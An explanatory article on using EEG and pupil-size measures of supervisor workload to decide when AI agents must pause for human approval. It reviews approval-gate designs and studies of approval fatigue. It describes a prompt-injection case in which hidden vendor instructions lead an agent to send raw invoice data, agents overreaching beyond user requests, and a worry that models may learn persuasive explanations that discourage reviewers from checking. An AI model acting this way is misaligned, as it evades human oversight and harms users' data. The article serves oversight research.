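# Using EEG and pupil measures of workload to decide when a human must approve an AI agent's actions

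## What is a workload-triggered approval gate?

A workload-triggered approval gate is a proposed safeguard for artificial-intelligence (AI) agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The gate would estimate the person's mental effort from brain signals or pupil size, and use the estimate to help decide when an agent must wait for human approval or hand a task back. The proposal combines two bodies of work that developed largely separately. Software engineers have built ways to keep a person in charge of AI agents, and aviation researchers have tried to measure the mental workload of pilots and air traffic controllers and use it to adjust the automation.

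Suppose one supervisor is watching five AI agents. One is moving customer records to a new database, another is paying invoices, and three are fixing faults in the company's software. Each occasionally stops to ask permission. For ten minutes, requests arrive faster than the supervisor can read them, until eleven are waiting. The supervisor wears an EEG headband, and a small camera under the screen tracks their pupils. Both devices are commercially available. Software that combines the two signals reports overload. Then the database agent asks to delete the old copy of the records. On a quiet day, the supervisor would check that the new copy is complete before approving. Now they may approve only to shorten the queue. A workload-triggered gate might hold the deletion until the measured workload falls, or send the request to a colleague.

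### How an agent asks permission

A chatbot typically answers one question at a time, while an AI agent uses the same kind of large language model to work through a whole task. It splits the request into steps, picks tools such as a database or a payment service, uses them, and reads the results before continuing. Because nobody scripts these steps, developers can't test them all in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list possible results, including silently deleted files, unauthorised payments and exposed private data.

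An approval gate is a rule that stops an agent's action until a person approves it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for engineers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a fairly typical design. When the agent proposes an action, a classifier sorts it by risk. Actions that only read data go ahead, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. The agent pauses while the reviewer sees the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the possible consequences, and it resumes only after an answer. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone else or the system blocks the action. AWS warns against sending every action to a person, because reviewers scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them, a problem called approval fatigue.

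Gates also differ in whether the person can edit an action or only approve or reject it. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers both options, which AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates with an agent that books employees' leave. Under user confirmation, the agent displays its proposed request, such as three days off from a certain date, and the employee clicks Confirm or Reject. If the employee confirms, the agent makes the booking. Under return of control, the agent passes the request to the surrounding application, which shows it to the employee in an editable form. The employee can correct the date if, for example, the leave starts on a Sunday. After the employee submits the form, the application makes the booking.

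When the application carries out the last step instead of the agent, it also becomes responsible for checking that step. In AWS's example, the agent checks the three days against a balance of five before it returns control. If the employee then changes the three to a hundred, the application has to catch the mistake because the agent doesn't check the new figure.

AWS closed this service to new customers on July 30, 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*). Its successor, AgentCore, still offers return of control through an "inline function tool", which pauses the agent and passes the pending call to the developer's code. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, similarly lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each call, according to the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The report also describes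 Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, which asked for confirmation before consequential actions, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

The difference between a button and a form matters for a gate that responds to workload. A yes/no button takes almost no effort to press, so an overloaded person can clear a queue without judging anything in it. A form encourages the person to look at the values, but filling it in adds work when they have little capacity to spare. Aviation has a more drastic arrangement, the handover, in which control of a moving aircraft passes between the automation and the pilot.

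### Mental workload and the instruments that read it

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Researchers still debate the details of the concept, but Hamann and Carstengerdes give the usual account in *Windows into the mind* (2026). A harder task uses more capacity. Overload occurs when none is left, so performance falls and the person makes errors. Underload occurs when a task demands so little that the person gets bored, stops paying attention, and no longer knows what is going on when a decision is suddenly needed. Hamann and Carstengerdes report a general belief in aviation that a medium level of workload is best.

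A supervisor of agents could plausibly face both conditions in one shift, with an hour of harmless requests and then a burst of difficult ones. Air traffic controllers experience the same pattern. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) draw on first-hand experience in the control tower of their country's busiest airport, where orderly traffic alternated with peaks that built quickly.

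Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers split the recording into frequency bands and look for changes in their strength as a task gets harder. Pupillometry measures the size of the pupil, usually with an infrared camera. The pupil widens slightly with mental effort, but also in dim light and when a person is excited or alarmed. Both measures are affected by things other than workload.

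A workload decoder is a statistical model that turns such signals into a score or a class such as "low" or "high". Most decoders need calibration, a short recording in which the person does tasks of known difficulty so that the model can learn how that person's signals change with effort. If the decoder's output changes the task while the person is still doing it, the system is a closed loop.

### Why the idea comes from aviation

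Pilots became supervisors of automation decades before office workers did. Hamann and Carstengerdes describe how watching instruments, gathering information and making decisions have largely replaced flying by hand in modern airliners. This makes the pilot's condition hard to see from outside. A car can detect drowsiness from the driver's steering, but a pilot in cruise flight hardly touches the controls, so researchers turned to physiological measures. The problem is more pressing now that airlines and manufacturers are considering flights with one pilot at the controls for part or all of the journey, because no second pilot would be there to notice the first one struggling.

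Automation that responds to such conditions can be adaptable, meaning that the person changes the division of labour, or adaptive, meaning that the machine changes it by taking on tasks or giving them back as circumstances shift. Airbus autopilots are already adaptive in a limited way, because they switch modes when they detect a new phase of flight. A more ambitious system would also respond to the pilot's state, and researchers have tested this in experiments using EEG and heart rate as triggers.

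Simulators made that research possible. A decoder needs labelled examples to learn to recognise high workload, and in a simulator the experimenter can label them because they set the difficulty. Hamann and Carstengerdes gave 35 participants a memory task adapted to flying, at four levels of difficulty, and checked the labels against the participants' ratings and performance. The ratings separated all four levels, but performance separated only three because the easier levels were too easy to tell apart. Even in a laboratory, the difficulty an experimenter intends can differ from the difficulty a person experiences.

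Grzeszczuk and colleagues set out stages for developing operator monitors, starting with volunteers playing a simple computer game, then moving to trainers that reproduce the core of the job, full simulators, and finally real work. Agent supervision would need its own stages. Approval requests are not labeled by difficulty, and two that look alike on the screen can take very different amounts of thought. For example, a request to delete a temporary file and a request to delete the only copy of a ledger may differ by a few characters in the file name.

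In the aviation model, automation helps an overloaded pilot by taking over some of the work. This transfers badly to supervising an AI agent, because the supervisor's work is to check the automation. An agent that approves its own requests to relieve an overloaded supervisor removes that check.

### Risk of the action and fitness of the supervisor

An approval gate has to account for both the risk of the proposed action and the reviewer's fitness to judge it at that moment. Existing gates are based almost entirely on risk. Bengio and colleagues report four triggers in Singapore's governance framework for agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. AWS tells engineers to consider the type of action, the resource it touches, and the request's frequency, time of day, source and any recent anomalies. All of these describe the agent or its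 request. AWS addresses the reviewer's condition only afterwards, by advising teams to check their records periodically for signs of fatigue and adjust the risk thresholds, which might improve later policy but cannot help with the current request.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, object that sorting by risk alone assumes a reviewer whose capacity never changes. Their example is a submarine technician who runs the combat control system and also reviews an AI system's security alerts. They propose estimating each alert's risk and the technician's capacity separately, and using both to determine how much the technician reviews. They also estimate the vessel's exposure to cyberattack separately from workload, because the two can move in opposite directions. During a routine communications window, the crew has little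 to do, but an intruder could get in through the open link. When the submarine is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, the crew is extremely busy, but an intrusion is unlikely.

A workload sensor provides information only about the supervisor's fitness, not about the risk of an action. If an agent is about to pay the wrong supplier, the supervisor's pupils and brain activity will not reflect the error unless the supervisor notices something odd. A gate that relied on the sensor alone would let dangerous actions through when the supervisor was comfortable and stop trivial ones when the supervisor was busy. The gate must therefore still classify actions by risk and use the workload reading as an additional input.

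The sensor also measures only part of a person's fitness to approve an action. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver must judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended outcomes, follow the agent's plan over many steps, and remember what the agent has already done. A rested, attentive accountant may still be unable to tell whether a request to restructure a database is sensible. A low workload score is also ambiguous, because the person could have capacity to spare or could have stopped reading the requests.

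### Sensors in today's agent products

A search in December 2026 found no deployed agent product that uses a workload sensor to decide when a person must approve an action. Some agent software uses brain signals for other purposes. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has an optional add-on that reads a consumer EEG headset. According to Nous Research's *Neuroskill Bci*, the add-on gives the agent a "cognitive load" score between 0 and 1, and if the score stays above 0.70, the agent should suggest a break or invite the user to write down what is on their mind. Users can also ask the agent whether they are ready for a demanding task. This is close to a fitness check, but the user has to ask for it, and the instructions do not connect the score to what the agent may do without approval. Nous Research labels the tool for research use only. A smaller open-source project, *MCP for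 Brain Computer Interface*, streams live EEG scores for focus, calm and attention into coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

The Hermes add-on builds on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *NeuroSkill™*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2026) criticize designers of agent systems for assuming that users have fixed needs and that their judgement stays stable under novelty and uncertainty. They propose giving the agent a searchable record of the user's mental state, for use in study, gaming and communication for people who cannot easily speak. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) describes a plan to test a chatbot that shortens and simplifies its answers when EEG and eye tracking indicate overload. In both projects, the signal changes how the software communicates with the user but does not change its permissions.

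The nearest prototype is a Google system described in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Robotic Cognitive Alignment* (Jenkins, 2026). It monitored a person's EEG with a consumer headset during a demanding task. When the EEG indicated high load, the system paused the main agent and queued its message until the person returned to baseline, while other agents kept working in the background. This design protects the person from interruption. An approval gate has to prevent unchecked actions, so the background agents would also have to stop before doing anything consequential.

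Conklin and colleagues make the closest argument, since they want the reviewer's capacity taken into account and cite the EEG experiments as a precedent. But they reject electrodes and eye trackers as too fragile and intrusive for a submarine watch, and would instead estimate workload from the vessel's data, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby. They present the link between those data and the quality of human review as an untested hypothesis.

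Hamann and Carstengerdes state that no aircraft yet has an assistance system that adapts to the pilot's state, and Grzeszczuk and colleagues found projects to monitor flight crews and controllers still in testing. Hamann and Carstengerdes think the precision needed depends on how the system uses the reading. If it only warns pilots that they are drifting into a bad state, detecting a change in demand may be enough. A system that acts without asking has to determine why demand changed and whether the pilot can still cope. The Hermes add-on falls under the looser standard because it only gives advice, but a gate that holds back an agent's action or takes a decision away from the agent's supervisor would have to meet the stricter one.

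## Why do people approve AI actions they should stop?

A workload-triggered gate is based on the assumption that supervisors approve dangerous actions because they are overloaded. If they mostly approve them for other reasons, a workload sensor would measure the wrong thing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a large experiment on how well people review an agent's requests. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic gave the experiment as a reason for the change. Anthropic sells the product and was comparing its own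 new feature with the method it wanted to replace.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of these commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

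The low catch rate at the start matters at least as much as the later decline. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. If testers had kept catching 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 180 instead of 143 and still approved more than 870.

The decline is hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the command's position at random. People who click quickly might reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and also be worse at spotting danger. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of prompts, but most real prompts are harmless, so this figure does not measure how many bad actions users approve.

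The experiment also does not show that careful review is useless. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

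### Four causes of a bad approval

The database agent's supervisor might approve deleting the old customer records before the new copy is complete. This mistake has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different workload readings.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Likely workload during the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Too much is happening at once, so the supervisor approves without checking | High |
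| Habituation | After many harmless requests, the supervisor approves by reflex | Low |
| Fatigue | The supervisor is too tired to keep up the effort of checking | High if they struggle on, low if they stop trying |
| Lack of knowledge or context | The supervisor checks, but lacks the expertise or information to see the problem | Low, medium or high |

A habituated supervisor would probably not trigger an overload alarm, and an underload alarm would not show whether the supervisor was habituated or the requests really were easy. Lack of knowledge produces no consistent signal, because a supervisor who doesn't understand a request may struggle with it or may see nothing wrong and approve it calmly.

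The term "approval fatigue" does not settle which cause is at work, because habituation, tiredness or both could produce the decline in scrutiny.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can make all of these problems worse. A supervisor who is not really judging a request will tend to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues write that people favour quick mental shortcuts over careful reasoning, especially when overloaded. They also describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A typical approval prompt encourages anchoring because it shows the agent's proposal before asking for a verdict.

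### Missing context

The reason with the clearest evidence is that the approval prompt can leave out information the person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary, so a supervisor who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the original instruction.

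Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
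| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The group with the lowest workload made the worst decisions, approving more than half of the unsafe requests. Reading evidence takes effort, so their low workload may mean they read less of it. A gate that used low workload as a sign that someone was fit to approve actions would have relied most on this group.

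These are differences between groups, so they don't show that any one person decides better when working harder. The analysis was exploratory, and the benefit of reorganising the same facts could be chance. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The larger improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The participants also handled one request at a time, with no queue, and a score of 44 is far from the top of the scale, so the experiment provides little evidence about overload.

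Even people who check can miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent while recording their gaze and pulse. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that the available tests did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks, did not produce evidence that would expose the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

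Better displays do not necessarily prevent mistaken approvals. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps to help people find errors faster in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Participants became more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate.

Similar problems occur outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Nobody was deciding whether to approve each action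 in those cases, so measuring the user's workload would have helped only if the gate could override that setting.

### Habituation and fatigue

Many programmers say they have stopped reading permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about these requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using a fast agent.

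Over three quarters of the respondents, however, said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that people may not do so when they face a real prompt, although the two groups were different people in different settings. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently can push back, but they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach, so the gap does not measure how well they spot danger.

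Approval of AI agents' work can also rise gradually as people review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The submissions stayed roughly the same size. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient about all code.

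Yu and colleagues think habituation under growing workload best explains why reviewers approved more and checked less, but they also consider two alternatives. The agents' code may have improved, which could make the change reasonable. Or the reviewers may have had too much to do, since the median time between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time could be waiting, so it doesn't measure how hard reviewers were thinking. The data also don't include how many defects reviewers let through, so we can't tell how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

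Fatigue is just as hard to separate from habituation in Anthropic's experiment. Someone who has answered 50 prompts has had more time to get tired and more practice at clicking yes. A rest break would help distinguish the two, because a tired person should recover, while a habituated person might keep clicking yes until a prompt looked different. Anthropic does not report such a test.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" over periods longer than a single session, as habituation gradually turns into lack of knowledge. As an agent takes over a task, its supervisor gets less practice at it and loses some of the skill needed to judge the agent's work. The supervisor also loses track of what is happening, and so is least prepared when something rare and serious goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983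 and called it an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training, because developers often use people's approvals as feedback for improving a model. If tired supervisors approve requests because the explanation sounds fluent, the model may learn to produce fluent explanations that discourage later supervisors from checking.

This position paper reports no experiment. It draws on research into earlier automation, accounts from programmers, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions. Writing an essay is quite different from approving an agent's actions, and none of this evidence comes from following supervisors of agents for months to see whether they miss more. The paper addresses the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents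 for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authorisation for a plan already unfolding. That is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. The proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotating supervisors between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

### How often should an agent ask?

If repeated requests make reviewers less careful, agents should perhaps ask for approval less often. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a simulated reviewer who tires, but the results of experiments with people are less simple.

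Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the matter as a scheduling problem. An agent works through a series of steps, and an error in one step spoils those that follow. If each step has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that the first error since the last check occurs at step *m* is

*p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*).

If the agent has a probability *p* of 0.9 of getting each step right, its chance of completing ten steps without an error is about 35%. At each checkpoint, the user either confirms the result or finds the first error, corrects it, and waits while the agent repeats the work. Frequent checks take time, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo. The model calculates the expected total time for every possible spacing of checkpoints and selects the schedule with the lowest.

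In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut the average time per task from 264.7 seconds, with checking only at the end, to 228.9 seconds. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

The experiment measured speed and preference, but not whether people missed dangerous actions. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had reason to stay alert, and every error could be repaired by repeating some steps, unlike the deletion of a database's only copy. A schedule designed to save time would also include fewer checks as the agent became more reliable, which is when Mitchell and colleagues would expect supervisors to be least ready for a failure. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest that high-stakes actions may need mandatory checks regardless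 of the agent's estimated accuracy.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured unwanted approvals among 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked about all 18 actions approved 40% of the requests for these seven. When an AI reviewer handled the safest actions and left 10 prompts, people approved 46% of such requests. A third group, who wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average, approved 67%.

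So fewer prompts did not bring better scrutiny. The last figure should be treated with caution, because people in that group saw only the types of request they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan later added participants to the group without random assignment. Some "unwanted" actions may also have been welcome, since almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The decisions took little more than two minutes in total, which is too short to test whether fewer prompts would help over a working day, but the results do show that people can approve a lot of overreach without being tired.

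### The evidence for overload

The evidence for overload is mostly indirect. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that there was no way to go through all the requests. In interviews before the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said that when they were really busy, they might not even notice that they had stopped thinking about the AI's output. These accounts are plausible and fit the longer delays that Yu and colleagues found. But none of the experiments placed supervisors under measured overload and counted how many dangerous actions they approved.

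A long queue of requests can come with either high or low mental workload. Someone facing a hundred requests may try to read them all and become overloaded. They may also give up and approve everything, which takes less effort. A sensor might then show overload for a few minutes and return to normal just as the person stopped checking.

The evidence so far is strongest for lack of context, because when Hossain and colleagues changed the information on the screen, the rate of unsafe approvals changed too. Habituation could explain the surveys, the field data and the decline in Anthropic's experiment, but so could a mixture of fatigue and reasonable trust. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give supervisors the same dangerous requests at slow and fast rates, before and after a break, and with brief and full information, while recording their workload.

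## How are brain signals and pupil size turned into a workload score?

A workload decoder reduces a continuous recording to one number that a gate can compare with a limit. The designer's choices at each step affect what that number means and how late it arrives. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) gives an unusually full account of all the steps for EEG. The researchers recorded 12 student air traffic controllers in a simulator in Toulouse and computed a score for each of them while they worked.

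### From electrodes to frequency bands

Each student wore nine wet electrodes: five over the front of the head, three over the parietal region towards the back, and one on the forehead. The equipment sampled each electrode 256 times a second. A filter kept only frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz (cycles per second), which removed slow drift, mains hum and some muscle noise.

Blinks need separate treatment because they produce a much larger voltage than the brain does, and part of it falls in a frequency band that decoders use to detect workload. Aricò and colleagues used the forehead electrode as a template. From the calibration recordings, they estimated how much of a blink reaches each of the other electrodes, and the software subtracted that share whenever it detected a blink. For example, if 30% of the forehead signal normally appears at another electrode, the software subtracts 30 microvolts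 from that electrode's signal when a blink measures 100 microvolts at the forehead. Another method, independent component analysis, splits the recording into statistically separate sources, deletes those that look like eye movements, and recombines the rest. In *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices*, Al-Hudhud, Alqahtani and colleagues (2019) used this second method in a prototype office that adjusted the light and temperature to suit a worker's brain signals, and tested the prototype on two people.

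In the Toulouse experiment, the software then cut the signal into two-second windows, starting a new one every eighth of a second. It discarded any window in which the voltage exceeded 100 microvolts in either direction, drifted too steeply, or jumped by more than 25 microvolts from one sample to the next. Talking and moving cause many of these faults. Controllers probably talk more in heavy traffic, so this kind of cleaning may remove the most data when the operator is busiest.

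For each remaining window, the software calculated the signal's power, or strength, at each frequency. A two-second window can separate frequencies half a hertz apart. Because people's brain rhythms differ slightly in speed, Aricò and colleagues set each student's frequency band limits individually.

### Theta, alpha and the engagement index

The decoder used two bands, theta (roughly 4 to 8 hertz) from the frontal electrodes and alpha (8 to 12 hertz) from the parietal ones. As a task gets harder, frontal theta tends to rise and parietal alpha tends to fall. Alpha is strongest when a person is awake but relaxed, especially with closed eyes, so a drop suggests the person has started processing something. *Brain enhancement through cognitive training* links the rise in theta to allocating attention and the drop in alpha to processing meaning in long-term memory. A decoder can work even if these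 explanations are wrong, as long as the signals change consistently with workload.

The change is more consistent for theta. *Linking the multiple-demand cognitive control system to human electrophysiological activity* cites a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 723 participants, in which harder tasks raised theta by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered alpha by only 0.25. Beta, a faster band from about 12 to 30 hertz, rose by 0.50.

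Individual experiments often depart from this pattern. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which having to memorise more lowered alpha without changing theta, while having to recognise more raised theta without changing alpha. In *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates*, a multitasking experiment, theta and beta rose with load, but alpha rose at three electrodes instead of falling. Theta also increases as people become less alert, according to *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*. This matters for a gate because a rise in theta could mean that the supervisor is either working hard or getting drowsy.

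Some systems use a fixed ratio of bands instead of training a classifier. The task load index divides frontal theta by parietal alpha, so both of the usual changes push it up. The engagement index, which the first brain-controlled adaptive automation used, is

engagement = β / (α + θ),

where the letters stand for power in the beta, alpha and theta bands, pooled over four central and parietal electrodes. Its purpose is to capture how alert and actively involved a person is. Beta accompanies active thinking, while alpha and theta accompany relaxation and drowsiness, so the index should fall when someone's attention drifts.

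Engagement differs from load, and the two ratios can move in opposite directions. Suppose that during an easy task theta is 4 units, alpha 8 and beta 3 at every electrode, and that a harder task changes theta to 8 and alpha to 5. The task load index more than triples, from 0.5 to 1.6. The engagement index falls from 0.25 to 0.23, because the rise in theta outweighs the fall in alpha. If beta had also risen, to 4, the engagement index would have risen to 0.31. Idesis and colleagues consider it unclear which ratio works better. The one comparison they cite favoured the task load index but had four participants.

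### From bands to a score

Aricò and colleagues used a classifier that selected the features and their weights. Before the main experiment, each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The candidate features were the power at each electrode in half-hertz steps, several dozen in all. The classifier added them one at a time, starting with the one that best separated the easy windows from the hard ones, and stopped when another would have added little. Without a stopping rule, a classifier can pick up accidental differences between two short recordings and then fail on new data.

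The result is a weighted sum:

*y*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*t*) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the value of feature *i* in the window at time *t*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and *b* is a constant. The workload index is the average of *y* over the last 30 seconds.

For example, a hypothetical decoder might use two features, frontal theta and parietal alpha, each measured as a deviation from the person's calibration average. Their weights are 0.3 and −0.2, and the constant is 0.5. Because alpha's weight is negative, a drop in alpha raises the score.

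| Window | Theta | Alpha | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.50 |

The average is 0.59. If the limit is 0.48, the decoder classifies workload as high, even though the second window alone falls below the limit. Averaging matters because single windows are this noisy in practice.

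Averaging also delays the score. Aricò and colleagues worked with controllers and human-factors experts to choose a 30-second window, as a compromise between a steady reading and automation that switches on soon enough. If a burst of approval requests makes the raw score jump from 0.2 to 0.8, the 30-second average passes 0.48 after 14 seconds. When the burst ends, the average takes 16 seconds to fall back below 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers shown only a short description typically decided in about 16 seconds, so a supervisor could well answer the first risky request in a burst before the gate reacts. Idesis and colleagues note that some researchers use windows as short as three seconds, which give a faster but noisier reading.

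An index score of 0.59 means that the person's brain activity looks somewhat more like the hard calibration run than the easy one. It does not mean that 59% of their mental capacity is in use.

### Choosing the threshold

To act on the score, the system needs a threshold above which it treats workload as high. Lowering the threshold catches more of the hard windows but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. For every threshold, it plots the true positive rate (the share of hard windows that the decoder labels high) against the false positive rate (the share of easy windows that it labels high). A perfect decoder would reach the corner where the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.

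Aricò and colleagues chose the threshold whose point on the curve lies closest to that corner. The distance is

*d* = √(FPR² + (1 − TPR)²),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With invented figures for three thresholds, the calculation looks like this:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
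| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The rule selects 0.5. In the experiment, the students' thresholds averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

This rule gives a missed hard window the same weight as a false alarm. That may suit a radar screen that only hides irrelevant aircraft when the controller is busy. For an approval step before an irreversible deletion, a designer might prefer the threshold of 0.3, which misses 5% of the hard windows instead of 22% but raises more than twice as many false alarms.

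To avoid testing the classifier on its own training data, Aricò and colleagues split the calibration windows into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each part. But consecutive windows share 94% of their signal. If neighbouring windows are put in different parts, the test data will nearly duplicate the training data, and the curve will look better than it should.

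Some systems rank a person's scores against each other instead of using the curve. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026) describes an EEG agent that computes a visual load score from electrodes at the back of the head, then labels the lowest third of each recording "low", the middle third "medium" and the top third "high". The paper warns against treating these labels as three validated mental states. Because they are relative, a third of each recording is labelled "high" even if the supervisor's workload was low throughout.

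### What the pupil responds to

Pupil size requires less processing than brain signals because a camera measures it directly. The pupil widens slightly during mental effort, which researchers call the task-evoked pupillary response. According to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (Bend, Gödker and colleagues, 2026), this response typically begins 100 to 200 milliseconds after the mental work starts and fades soon after the work ends. Responses to emotion usually last longer.

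A ring of muscle narrows the pupil, and radial muscles widen it. The branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action tends to widen the pupil, which is one reason researchers treat pupil size as a sign of arousal. Many also link pupil size to the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical that regulates alertness and attention. *The Pupil‐Brain System at Rest* summarises an influential theory that these cells fire in short bursts when a person is responding to relevant events, and at a sustained higher rate when attention is loose and exploratory.

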